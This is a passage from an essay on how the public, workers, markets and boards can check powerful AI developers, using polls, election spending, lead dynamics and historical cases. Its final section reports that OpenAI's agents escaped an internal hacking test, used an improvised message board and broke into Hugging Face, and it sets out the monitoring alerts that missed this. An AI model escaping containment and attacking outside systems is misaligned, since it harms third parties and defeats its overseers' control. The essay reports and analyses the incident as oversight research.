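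The main legal obstacle is competition law, which usually treats competitors who agree on a price as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, or their counterparts elsewhere, to create a safe harbour, a rule defining which joint ventures are lawful. A statement from the two agencies wouldn't stop a private company from suing, so an act of Congress would be safer. Vincent and colleagues also want clearer data protection rules and suggest that American states may be able to shield some arrangements from federal competition law. Copyright matters just as much, because nobody will pay for information they can lawfully take.

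Collective bargaining would give the most leverage over new information, such as tomorrow's news. It would do little about information that models have already been trained on, and a developer might buy from newspapers that left the bargaining group. High fees could also keep out start-ups. Vincent and colleagues suggest that intermediaries could let everyone except the market leaders use some material freely, and they acknowledge that organised labour can become a cartel too. Their proposal doesn't fully answer Stigler's objection, since a newspaper that receives a share of a developer's revenue has a reason to want that revenue to grow.

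### Customers' money

A single subscriber has almost no leverage, and even a large boycott might not hurt much. If a million people cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, a developer with $50 billion in annual sales would lose $240 million a year, or about 0.5%.

Large buyers can do better. Many American hospitals already buy supplies through purchasing groups, and such a group could refuse to buy from any AI developer that won't accept outside testing or promise a year's notice before ending a service. It could also copy the food chains by running an open model for part of its work, so that the developer couldn't count on the next contract. Hospitals would probably use this leverage to protect themselves first. They have less reason to pay more for a model that is safer for strangers, unless their patients demand it or the law requires it.

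### What the public wants

Voting lets people withhold consent even if they will never buy an AI product and have nothing to sell to its makers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) report on two large polls, taken seven months apart, in which almost the same share of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) report on possible remedies. The Annenberg Public Policy Center ran a survey asking whether the government had done enough, and the Miami Herald reported its sample size.

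| Poll | Whom it asked | Question, in brief | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 adults, February 2026 | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Change Research, in Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Should rules be stricter, even if the US might lose its lead to China? | A majority for stricter rules |
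| Verasight | 1,690 adults, July 2026 | Should the federal government be able to block a risky system? | 80% in favour |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 2,140 adults, September 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 adult citizens | Has the government done too little to regulate AI? | 65% too little |

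The wording matters most in the Verasight poll, because few people would defend a system described as risky in the question. The Change Research result is stronger evidence, since the question mentions the drawback that opponents of regulation usually stress. In the AP-NORC poll, about 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

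Support for regulating AI is broad, but most people care more about other issues. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of respondents wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Only 21% put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living, though AI's share had tripled since the previous December.

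People also disagree about who should do the regulating. When Navigator Research asked respondents to pick up to three bodies they trusted most, 48% chose independent experts and 33% chose a new federal agency. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports that in the Pew survey, 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted the companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% thought neither party could handle AI well. A politician can't easily tell from these answers which law would win votes.

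### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the November 2026 congressional elections. Super PACs are political funds that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its donors include Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic has given millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money goes to elections.

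NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that Public First, by its own count, spent more than $63 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that found a smaller total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI law who was running for Congress. In the June Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry then became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

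In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress won, with two races still undecided, while 10 of Public First's 17 won. Leading the Future had mostly chosen safe seats for the general election, so its higher success rate is poor evidence that its money changed votes. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, including $205 million on a failed Senate campaign in Texas.

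Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Stan reports. The elections suggest that money can't easily make AI popular. But blocking a law takes fewer allies than passing one. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop it. The industry's allies may also be unreliable. The network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI rules that its donors oppose.

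Public First's victories came in a contest that was partly between rival developers and their investors, so they weren't purely victories for the public. Two of its winners, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado, and both had help from a network with money from Anthropic's founder. Voters also choose a Congress only every two years, and a developer can train and release several new models in that time.

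### When machines can do the work

A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and AI may let many employers manage without them. Daron Acemoglu, who doubts many claims about AI's effect on productivity, told Guggenheim that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade.

Suppose a general strike would halt $10 billion of work a day if machines could do none of it. If machines could do 10% of that work, the strike would still halt $9 billion. If that share then doubled every two years, the strike would halt $8 billion after two years, $6 billion after four and $2 billion after six. Workers would lose most of their leverage within six years at that pace, but would keep most of it for a decade at Acemoglu's.

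That calculation treats all work as interchangeable. If machines do nine of the ten jobs in a port, the people who do the tenth can still close it, and they may be able to demand more than before. Once a machine can do the tenth job, they lose their leverage almost immediately. This can happen while they are still employed, since an employer who could replace them within a week has little to fear from a strike. In 1981 President Reagan was able to dismiss more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, despite their rare skills, because supervisors, military staff and controllers who stayed at work could keep enough flights going.

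AI researchers could be among the first workers to lose their leverage. According to Nolan, Anthropic reported in June that Claude already wrote most of the code the company added to its own systems. The employees who can most directly stop a dangerous project may therefore have only a few years in which refusing to work on it would matter.

They and other workers could use that time to win something more lasting. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that nineteenth-century elites gave more people the vote because they feared revolution. A promise of better treatment would not have satisfied the poor, since elites could have broken it once the unrest passed. Workers today could similarly demand seats on company boards or a legal right to halt unsafe work while they can still strike.

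Public ownership is another possibility. Alaska pays its residents a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and a fund that owned shares in AI companies could pay people whose labour nobody needed. But an income alone wouldn't give them any control. For that, someone independent of both the companies and the government would have to vote the shares on their behalf.

Communities can also refuse to host a data centre, a power that doesn't depend on their usefulness as workers. But refusing may block cancer research as well as dangerous experiments, and the developer can often build somewhere else.

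### The mob

An organised public can become dangerous too. Vitalik Buterin fears the big mob partly because people with many separate aims could unite behind a single leader. Anger about AI could help such a leader win power, and he might then take over the systems his followers had wanted to restrain.

Union leaders have often been too powerful. John L. Lewis, whom Galbraith mentions as an organiser of the steelworkers, led the American miners' union for forty years and appointed many of its district officers. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied an exception, the American printers' union, where two parties regularly competed for office. They gave much of the credit for this competition to the printers' social clubs and self-governing local branches, where opponents of the leadership could meet and gain experience.

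Workers and users would be better represented by separate organisations with limited purposes, such as a union for researchers, a data intermediary for each profession and a purchasing group for hospitals. Their leaders should face elections they might lose, and members should be able to leave without losing their livelihood. A government could also consult citizens chosen by lot, as Ireland did when an assembly of 99 people considered abortion before the 2018 referendum. Such an assembly can only advise, but it is hard for a demagogue to take over because nobody can campaign for a seat.

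Small organisations may be too weak to stop a developer on their own, but they can unite behind one demand while keeping their own leaders. Similarly, the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" backed the same request despite their disagreements. One OpenAI employee who signed thought the world might urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development, while another promised to fight any permanent pause.

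## Whether a lead in AI grows or fades

Unions, data intermediaries and new agencies take years to build. Whether there is enough time depends on whether the leading developer's advantage grows or fades. If it fades, as Schumpeter would have expected, rivals and open models may restrain the leader without a deliberately built counterweight. If being ahead helps a developer get further ahead, the leader may become too powerful to restrain before a counterweight is ready, so the counterweight has to be built before the lead grows that large. People who share fears about a dominant developer can therefore want different remedies.

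### How a lead compounds

Suppose developer A has a capability of 100 on some scale and developer B has 80. Under proportional growth, both improve by the same percentage each year. If that is 50%, the gap in points grows, but A stays 25% ahead. Under increasing returns, the more capable developer improves by a larger percentage. In the right-hand half of the table, each developer's yearly percentage growth is half its capability, so a developer at 100 grows by 50% and one at 80 by 40%.

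| Year | Proportional growth: A and B | A's lead | Increasing returns: A and B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 and 80 | 25% | 100 and 80 | 25% |
| 1 | 150 and 120 | 25% | 150 and 112 | 34% |
| 2 | 225 and 180 | 25% | 263 and 175 | 50% |
| 3 | 338 and 270 | 25% | 607 and 327 | 85% |
| 4 | 506 and 405 | 25% | 2,449 and 863 | 184% |

Copying narrows developer A's lead over developer B, because B can read A's research, hire A's staff and study A's products. If both grow by 50% a year and B also closes a quarter of the remaining gap each year, A's lead shrinks from 25% to 7% in four years.

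AI development probably involves both increasing returns and copying. If B copies at the same rate under increasing returns, A's lead starts at 25% and is 24%, 25%, 28% and 37% over the next four years. Copying roughly offsets the compounding for the first two years, so an observer would conclude that the lead was stable. A stable lead is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the lead won't grow later.

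### What three months are worth

A lead can also come to matter more without getting longer. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. She argues that the same few months would mean a much larger gap in capability if AI greatly accelerated AI research.

If a rival reaches every level of capability three months after the leader, the leader is ahead by whatever it gained in the last three months. If capability doubles every *D* months, a leader that is *L* months ahead is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as its rival. A three-month lead therefore makes the leader about 1.7 times as capable if capability doubles every four months, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every month.

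A common measure of AI progress is the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete by itself. Globaia, which charts trends in AI, reports that this length doubles every four months. At that pace, when the leader's model can complete a 16-hour task, a rival three months behind can complete a task of about nine and a half hours. If the length doubled every month, the rival could complete only a two-hour task.

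A mild version of this has already happened. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. A three-month lead therefore amounted to about two points before the change and nearly four after it.

The formula leaves out a good deal:

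- It holds the rival's delay at three months. Copying could shorten the delay, and the leader's better research tools could lengthen it.
- It assumes that the pace continues. If the leader ran short of chips or ideas and stopped improving, the rival would draw level three months later.
- It treats capability as one number. A company might be far ahead in programming and level in biology.
- It says nothing about turning capability into power. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an argument by JS Denain and Anson Ho that predictions of rapid transformation often neglect how hard the new technology would be to build. A company with a brilliant design for a weapon still needs a factory.

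A rival or a government may not need to match the leader. A bank that wants to stop fraud needs a model good enough to spot it, and a better model matters to the bank only if criminals are using it.

### Who has been in front

The record so far supports the people who expect leads to fade. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the second-longest stay at the top, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024. The median stay was about seven weeks.

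Those figures are for models, and a company that replaces its own model at the top keeps its lead. Globaia counts 12 times in the same data when the lead passed from one company to another. Even so, companies have held the lead for an average of no more than about three months at a time since early 2024.

Some of the changes in the lead may not be real. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, but the plausible range for each ran from about 158 to about 170, so nobody could say with confidence which was better. This uncertainty hardly matters to the question of dominance, because if two developers are too close to rank, neither has a lead that nobody can catch.

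Experts have also overestimated how long leads would last. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra wrote several drafts of a paper on competition in AI. In September 2023 they described GPT-4 as well ahead of every other model. In their early 2024 draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, they put OpenAI and Google far ahead of the rest and thought it unclear whether anyone else's new models could compete. By November 2024, they reported in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. In blind comparisons of answers, people could be expected to prefer OpenAI's best model to the fourth-ranked developer's only 58% of the time.

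GPT-4's lead was longer than the public record suggests, because OpenAI finished training it in the summer of 2022 and did not release it for at least six months. OpenAI therefore had about a year and a half to use an exceptional model, yet its competitors still caught up. This is only weak evidence against the idea that leads in AI compound, because GPT-4 could do very little of an AI researcher's job. A model that can do much more of that job might help its developer stay ahead.

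### How far open models trail

Wide access depends on a different gap, between the best closed models and the best open-weight models. Researchers usually measure it as the time from when a closed model first reaches a score to when an open model matches it. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek's R1 matched several scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 4.3 months earlier.

*How far behind are open models?* applies this method to 17 tests, eight of which keep their questions private. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of the gap in hacking ability, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives the results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer estimates from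 the autumn.

| Source | Date | What the tests cover | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General capability | 3.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |
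| The Decoder, on AISI's results | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Assembling furniture from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The measured size of the lead depends heavily on the test. On Artificial Analysis's index, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. On Epoch's index, it scored slightly lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro had seven months earlier.

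The larger gap on private tests suggests that some developers of open models train on questions like the public ones, which would raise their scores on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* also finds that the gap has grown since January 2025 on both kinds of test. But people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. The lag is still probably longer than Epoch's four months. It is less clear whether the lag is growing, since AISI found that the gap in hacking was shrinking.

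Another limitation is that the method records a gap only when an open model closes it. This keeps comparisons between years fair, but if a closed developer reached a level that open models never matched, the average would leave out that gap. The estimates are therefore a good measure of how quickly open models caught up in the past, but a poor way to detect that they have stopped catching up.

Customers already treat the best open models as serious substitutes for some work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue, whereas nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1.

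However, open models may depend on the leaders' willingness to sell access to their own. A developer can train its model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. If the leaders kept their best models for their own staff, others could no longer copy them this way. Two or three companies could then stay level with one another while everyone else fell behind, leaving rivalry as a restraint without wide access.

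### The cost of staying in the race

A lead could also compound for ordinary commercial reasons. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but serving one more customer costs little, so the company with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer. Korinek and Vipra report that spending on computing for frontier systems roughly tripled every year for 15 years. The computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. At that growth rate, the computing for a frontier model would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2031.

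As the cost of staying at the frontier rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. Suppose customers pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each developer must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can support six developers. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples each year while the surplus from customers only doubles, the market can support four developers after one year, two after two years and one after three. If the surplus also triples each year, it can still support six.

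So far revenue seems to have kept up with costs. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the whole market in 2023. By August 2026 Anthropic alone had revenue of more than $65 billion a year, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That is over 20 times the 2023 estimate for the whole market, while spending that tripled annually would have grown nearly 30-fold. With other developers' sales included, the market has probably grown about as fast as spending. It can't keep growing that fast forever, because no industry can become larger than the whole economy.

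Early developers have other advantages. Researchers prefer to work where chips are plentiful, so a newcomer has to pay extra to attract them. By 2024, 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-gathering software. A company that had collected their articles before then had data that latecomers would have to buy. Customers also tend to stay with what they know. In late 2024, OpenAI still led in users and sales even though its technical lead had nearly disappeared.

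But the forces that made social networks so hard to challenge are weaker in AI. A social network becomes more useful to someone when her friends join, while a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing when her friends sign up. User data does help improve a model, but the economist Joshua Gans has shown that if each extra batch helps less than the one before, the advantage can pass to the company that is behind.

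Market shares support this. At the end of 2023, products based on OpenAI's models, including Microsoft's, had 69% of the market and Google had 7%. Anthropic was so small that the estimate included it under "others". Less than three years later, it had become one of the largest AI businesses in the world.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest reason to expect a lead in AI to compound is what Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. A developer with better internal models than its competitors can build its next model faster, and that model speeds up work on the one after it. They say this holds only if further progress does not become too much harder. If AI made research twice as productive but each new advance took twice as much research, progress would continue at the old speed.

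AI developers supply most of the evidence that AI is taking over research. Google said in 2024 that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic made this estimate itself, using its own models to rate the work, so outsiders have reason to be cautious about it.

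Even if the 26% figure is right, we can't tell from it how much faster research is. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would take 74% as long as before, making it about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly, and to multiply it by ten, 90%. A steadily rising share would therefore have modest effects for a long time and very large ones as it neared 100%. AI also helps people with the work they still lead, so the true speedup could be greater than 1.35 times.

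METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year is better evidence, because METR saw internal data. But it covers only well-specified tasks, where a computer can often check the answer and training is easiest. General measures have not shown a sustained doubling. Epoch AI's index did start rising nearly twice as fast in 2024, but Epoch AI notes that this coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the best score rose at about 16 points a year, hardly faster than before.

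The pace may have picked up more recently. Globaia puts the top score at 174, which implies a rise of roughly 20 points a year or more since April. Revisions could explain part of that, since Epoch's score for GPT-5.5 Pro rose by about two points between its May and July tables. A few more months of data should show whether this is the start of a faster trend.

Today's models also lack some skills that a researcher needs. Epoch AI had models play a complicated board game repeatedly to see whether they learned from their mistakes, and by July it had found little evidence that they did. In another test, models worked alone for up to several weeks to rebuild real computer programs from scratch, and the best scored 56%. An AI that can write large programs but can't learn much from a failed experiment would speed up research but couldn't run it. Developers are working hard on this weakness, and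 nobody knows how long it will last.

### Signs that a lead is compounding

The most useful measurements would be these:

| Measurement | Sign of compounding | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| How long one company stays in front | Its stays at the top get longer | Anyone, for released models |
| Scores that no rival has matched | They stay unmatched for longer | Anyone, for released models |
| Cost of a frontier model compared with sales | The cost grows faster, and developers drop out | Investors, where companies publish accounts |
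| Gap between the best internal model and the best released one | It widens | The company and any evaluators it admits |
| Time needed for a given improvement with the same computing power | It falls faster than at rival companies | The company and any evaluators it admits |
| Share of computing power that goes to the company's own research | It rises even though customers are waiting | The company and perhaps its cloud supplier |

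A company could measure the feedback loop directly by randomly assigning similar research teams either its newest model or the previous one and comparing how long they take to reach the same result. If the newer model's advantage grew with each release, the loop would be getting stronger. Outsiders can't run this experiment, but the evaluators Amodei wants inside every frontier company could ask for it. They would need permission to publish the result.

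Public rankings would reveal a runaway lead late, because they cover only released models. If a leader keeps its best model private for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, the rankings are six months out of date. They would understate the leader's capability by a factor of about 3 if capability doubled every four months, and by a factor of 64 if it doubled every month.

Someone who expects leads to fade could therefore still support a rule requiring developers to report these figures to a public body. Reporting would be far less of a burden than most restraints. It would also give early warning if leads were not fading, though the warning would be useful only if someone already had the authority to act on it.

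## How checks on powerful developers have held

The authority to stop a developer can fail when it matters, because its holder may be bribed, frightened, badly informed or too slow. In judging any past case, it helps to ask who held the check, what it could stop, whether anyone used it, and how long that took.

### The East India Company

The English East India Company began in 1600 as a group of merchants with a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia, and ended up governing much of India. Gautam Mukunda, in a column for Bloomberg, calls it the first company-state. It minted coins and ran courts. Its army of about 260,000 men was roughly twice the size of Britain's and swore loyalty to the company, not the Crown.

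In 1765 the company won the right to collect taxes in Bengal. Famine struck four years later, and the company raised the taxes. At least a million people died, and perhaps as many as ten million, according to Mukunda. Warren Hastings, who took charge of Bengal in 1772, reported that the company had collected more in 1771 than before the famine, although he thought a third of the inhabitants had died.

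Parliament had the legal power to intervene in the East India Company but had reasons to leave it alone. From 1767 the company paid the British Treasury £400,000 a year, so the government shared in the revenue from Bengal. In the 1770s nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned the company's shares or took its money.

Parliament eventually acted because the East India Company could not pay its debts and asked for a loan in 1772. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year and attached conditions in the Regulating Act, which appointed a governor-general and council for Bengal, set up a royal court in Calcutta and made the company show ministers its letters from India.

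Later restraints on the East India Company also came in stages. In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed handing control of the company to commissioners chosen by Parliament. The company campaigned against the bill, and King George III got the House of Lords to reject it by letting peers know that he would regard anyone who voted for it as an enemy. William Pitt's milder Act of 1784 created a Board of Control, through which ministers could rewrite the company's orders to India. In 1813 Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India, except in tea, and in 1833 it ended all the company's trading. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, it transferred the company's territory and army to the Crown.

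Parliament took eight years from the start of tax collection to pass its first serious restraint, and 93 years to end the company's rule. The 93 years overstate the delay, because ministers already had final authority over most Indian policy after 1784. But the famine happened during the first eight years, and later laws could not reverse the harm it did.

Parliament's check also did little for the people the company ruled. No Indian could vote for a member of Parliament before or after the Crown took over in 1858. Another famine killed more than five million people in the 1870s, under Crown rule. Parliament had moved power from shareholders to ministers, but Indians remained as dependent on the goodwill of others as before.

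### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870 with perhaps 4% of American oil-refining capacity. By 1880 it had about 90%. It bought out competitors and got secret discounts from the railways that they did not get. Its share fell to about 82% in 1899 and 64% in 1911, though historians' estimates vary by several percentage points.

The first check came from the state of Ohio, whose Supreme Court in 1892 ordered Standard Oil's Ohio company to leave the trust through which Rockefeller and his partners ran the whole business. They dissolved the trust on paper and in 1899 regrouped under a holding company in New Jersey, where the law allowed one company to own others.

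Companies can still choose a state with friendlier laws. Whitehead writes in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that American states now compete for large technology companies by offering their directors stronger legal protection. After a Delaware court struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla (a decision since overturned), he moved SpaceX to Texas and later merged xAI into the company.

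Federal law was harder to escape. Congress passed the Sherman Act against monopolies in 1890, and the government sued Standard in 1906. The Supreme Court ordered the company's break-up in May 1911, 21 years after Congress passed the law and about 30 after Standard's share reached 90%. But Standard obeyed within months, splitting into 34 companies.

People have long disputed whether the break-up was still necessary. Standard's defenders point out that its market share had been falling for years before the court acted. A huge oil discovery in Texas in 1901 had given new companies such as Gulf and Texaco supplies that Standard didn't control. The price of kerosene had also fallen from over 30 cents a gallon in 1869 to about 8 cents in 1885, while Standard was at its strongest. Schumpeter would have expected both the new competition and the falling prices.

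But Standard's share fell slowly, by about 1.5 percentage points a year from 1899 to 1911. At that rate it would have kept more than half of the market until about 1920. The law may also have contributed to the competition. The historian Joseph Pratt argued in 1980 that hostile state antitrust enforcement, especially in Texas, had discouraged Standard from taking over the new oilfields. If he is right, the courts were already helping competition before 1911, and nobody can say how far Standard's share would have fallen without them.

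The break-up didn't immediately create 34 real competitors either. Each shareholder received shares in all of the new companies, so the same people still owned them. Rockefeller became much richer as the shares rose. In Buterin's terms, the court had weakened the common agency without removing it. The companies began to compete seriously only after years of selling and merging.

A delay of decades was bearable because most of the damage was ruined competitors and overcharged customers. Those injuries were real, but a court could still stop them from continuing, whereas a late ruling would be no use against an engineered pandemic.

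### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's founders had tried to build a faster check into the company itself. A nonprofit board controlled the business, owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed him. Three of the four were outsiders who owned no shares, so they had both the independence Madison wanted and the legal power to dismiss him.

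OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but he returned four days later. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) attributes his return to an unprecedented staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and notes that most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

The directors' legal right to dismiss Altman was never in serious doubt, but they were in a weak position because almost everything OpenAI needed could leave. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to go. The employees also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. If the directors had held firm, they might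 have been left running a company with almost no staff while the same people built the same models at Microsoft.

The board also offered only a vague sentence about candour as an explanation, so employees had little reason to side with it over a popular chief executive. Evidence of serious misconduct might have divided the staff, and with more time to prepare, the directors might have found a successor whom investors trusted.

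The law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal found in 2024 that a breakdown in trust had caused it, not worries about the safety of OpenAI's products, so the episode doesn't prove that no board can stop a dangerous model. The firm thought the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct hadn't required them to remove him. Anyone who thinks the directors were wrong could even call the revolt a check that worked, since the staff reversed a bad decision in four days. In either case, the board's authority lasted only as long as the staff and investors accepted it.

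### The board after the restructuring

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's later restructuring to Altman's removal and return. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose), and the nonprofit became a foundation with a 26% stake in it.

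The attorneys general of California and Delaware had leverage over OpenAI's restructuring because they had to decide whether to object to it. They won 20 concessions, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original plan. OpenAI's foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. In safety and security decisions, the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders.

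On paper, the committee's power to halt a release improves on the directors' power in 2023 to dismiss the chief executive. Dismissing the chief executive threatened everyone's job and shares. Halting one release is a much smaller act, so staff and investors have less reason to revolt, and it is more believable that the committee would do it.

The doubts are about who holds the powers. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported that the foundation and the company had identical boards except for Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who leads the safety committee and sits only on the foundation's board. The foundation's directors would therefore mostly be reviewing their own decisions. Whitehead adds that many of them joined after Altman's return. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed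 its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Most of the nonprofit's directors lost their seats the one time they tried to overrule the chief executive.

Delaware tried to reduce the overlap between the boards of OpenAI's foundation and its company. The state's terms, set out in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two foundation directors, including the head of the safety committee, don't sit on the company's board. The company must also notify the attorney general before making significant governance changes. Two directors can't outvote the rest, but they can at least alert the attorney general, who is independent of Altman.

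At Anthropic, an independent trust can appoint a majority of the directors, while the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, Stokel-Walker reports. Nobody knows whose decision would stand if the trust's directors ordered a halt that the founders opposed. At SpaceX, Musk and other insiders hold shares with ten times the usual voting power. This gives Musk a clear majority of the votes, so in practice nobody else can dismiss him. The company also planned to use an exemption from the rule requiring an independent board.

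### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A developer can also promise to check itself. Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, but dropped the pledge in February 2026, after 29 months. It never announced a pause under the pledge.

To remove the pledge, Anthropic only had to publish a new version of a company document, whereas a bank can't stop keeping reserves just by revising its policy. No customer or regulator could challenge the removal in court, because Anthropic had made the promise to the public rather than to any specific party.

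The change can be defended as honest. If Anthropic would have broken the pledge as soon as a competitor pulled ahead, leaving it in place would have given the public false comfort, and lawmakers might have thought they had less to do. The company's admission that it might not stop alone made the case for a binding rule clearer. But it also confirmed that the pledge would probably have failed when people most needed it.

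Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November, Dario Amodei said the company would delay the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January to improve security and alignment. WPXI reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

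Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. It also notes that the company's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, and that new products continued to appear on schedule before the share offering. The post still accepts that the company postponed something, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Securities law, which was written to protect investors, thus gives the public some reason to trust a claim that no safety regulator could verify.

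### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face. The attack tested whether OpenAI's oversight would catch a serious failure in time to stop it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and other agents reaching the internet without permission |
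| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff on call decide that the test can continue |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face is at its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who is responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | Another OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
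| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents did it |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

The dates come mainly from OpenAI's own technical report, as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). By these dates, OpenAI had two warnings before the attack, and it took 23 days from the alert of 27 June to discover what its agents had done. The company concedes that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

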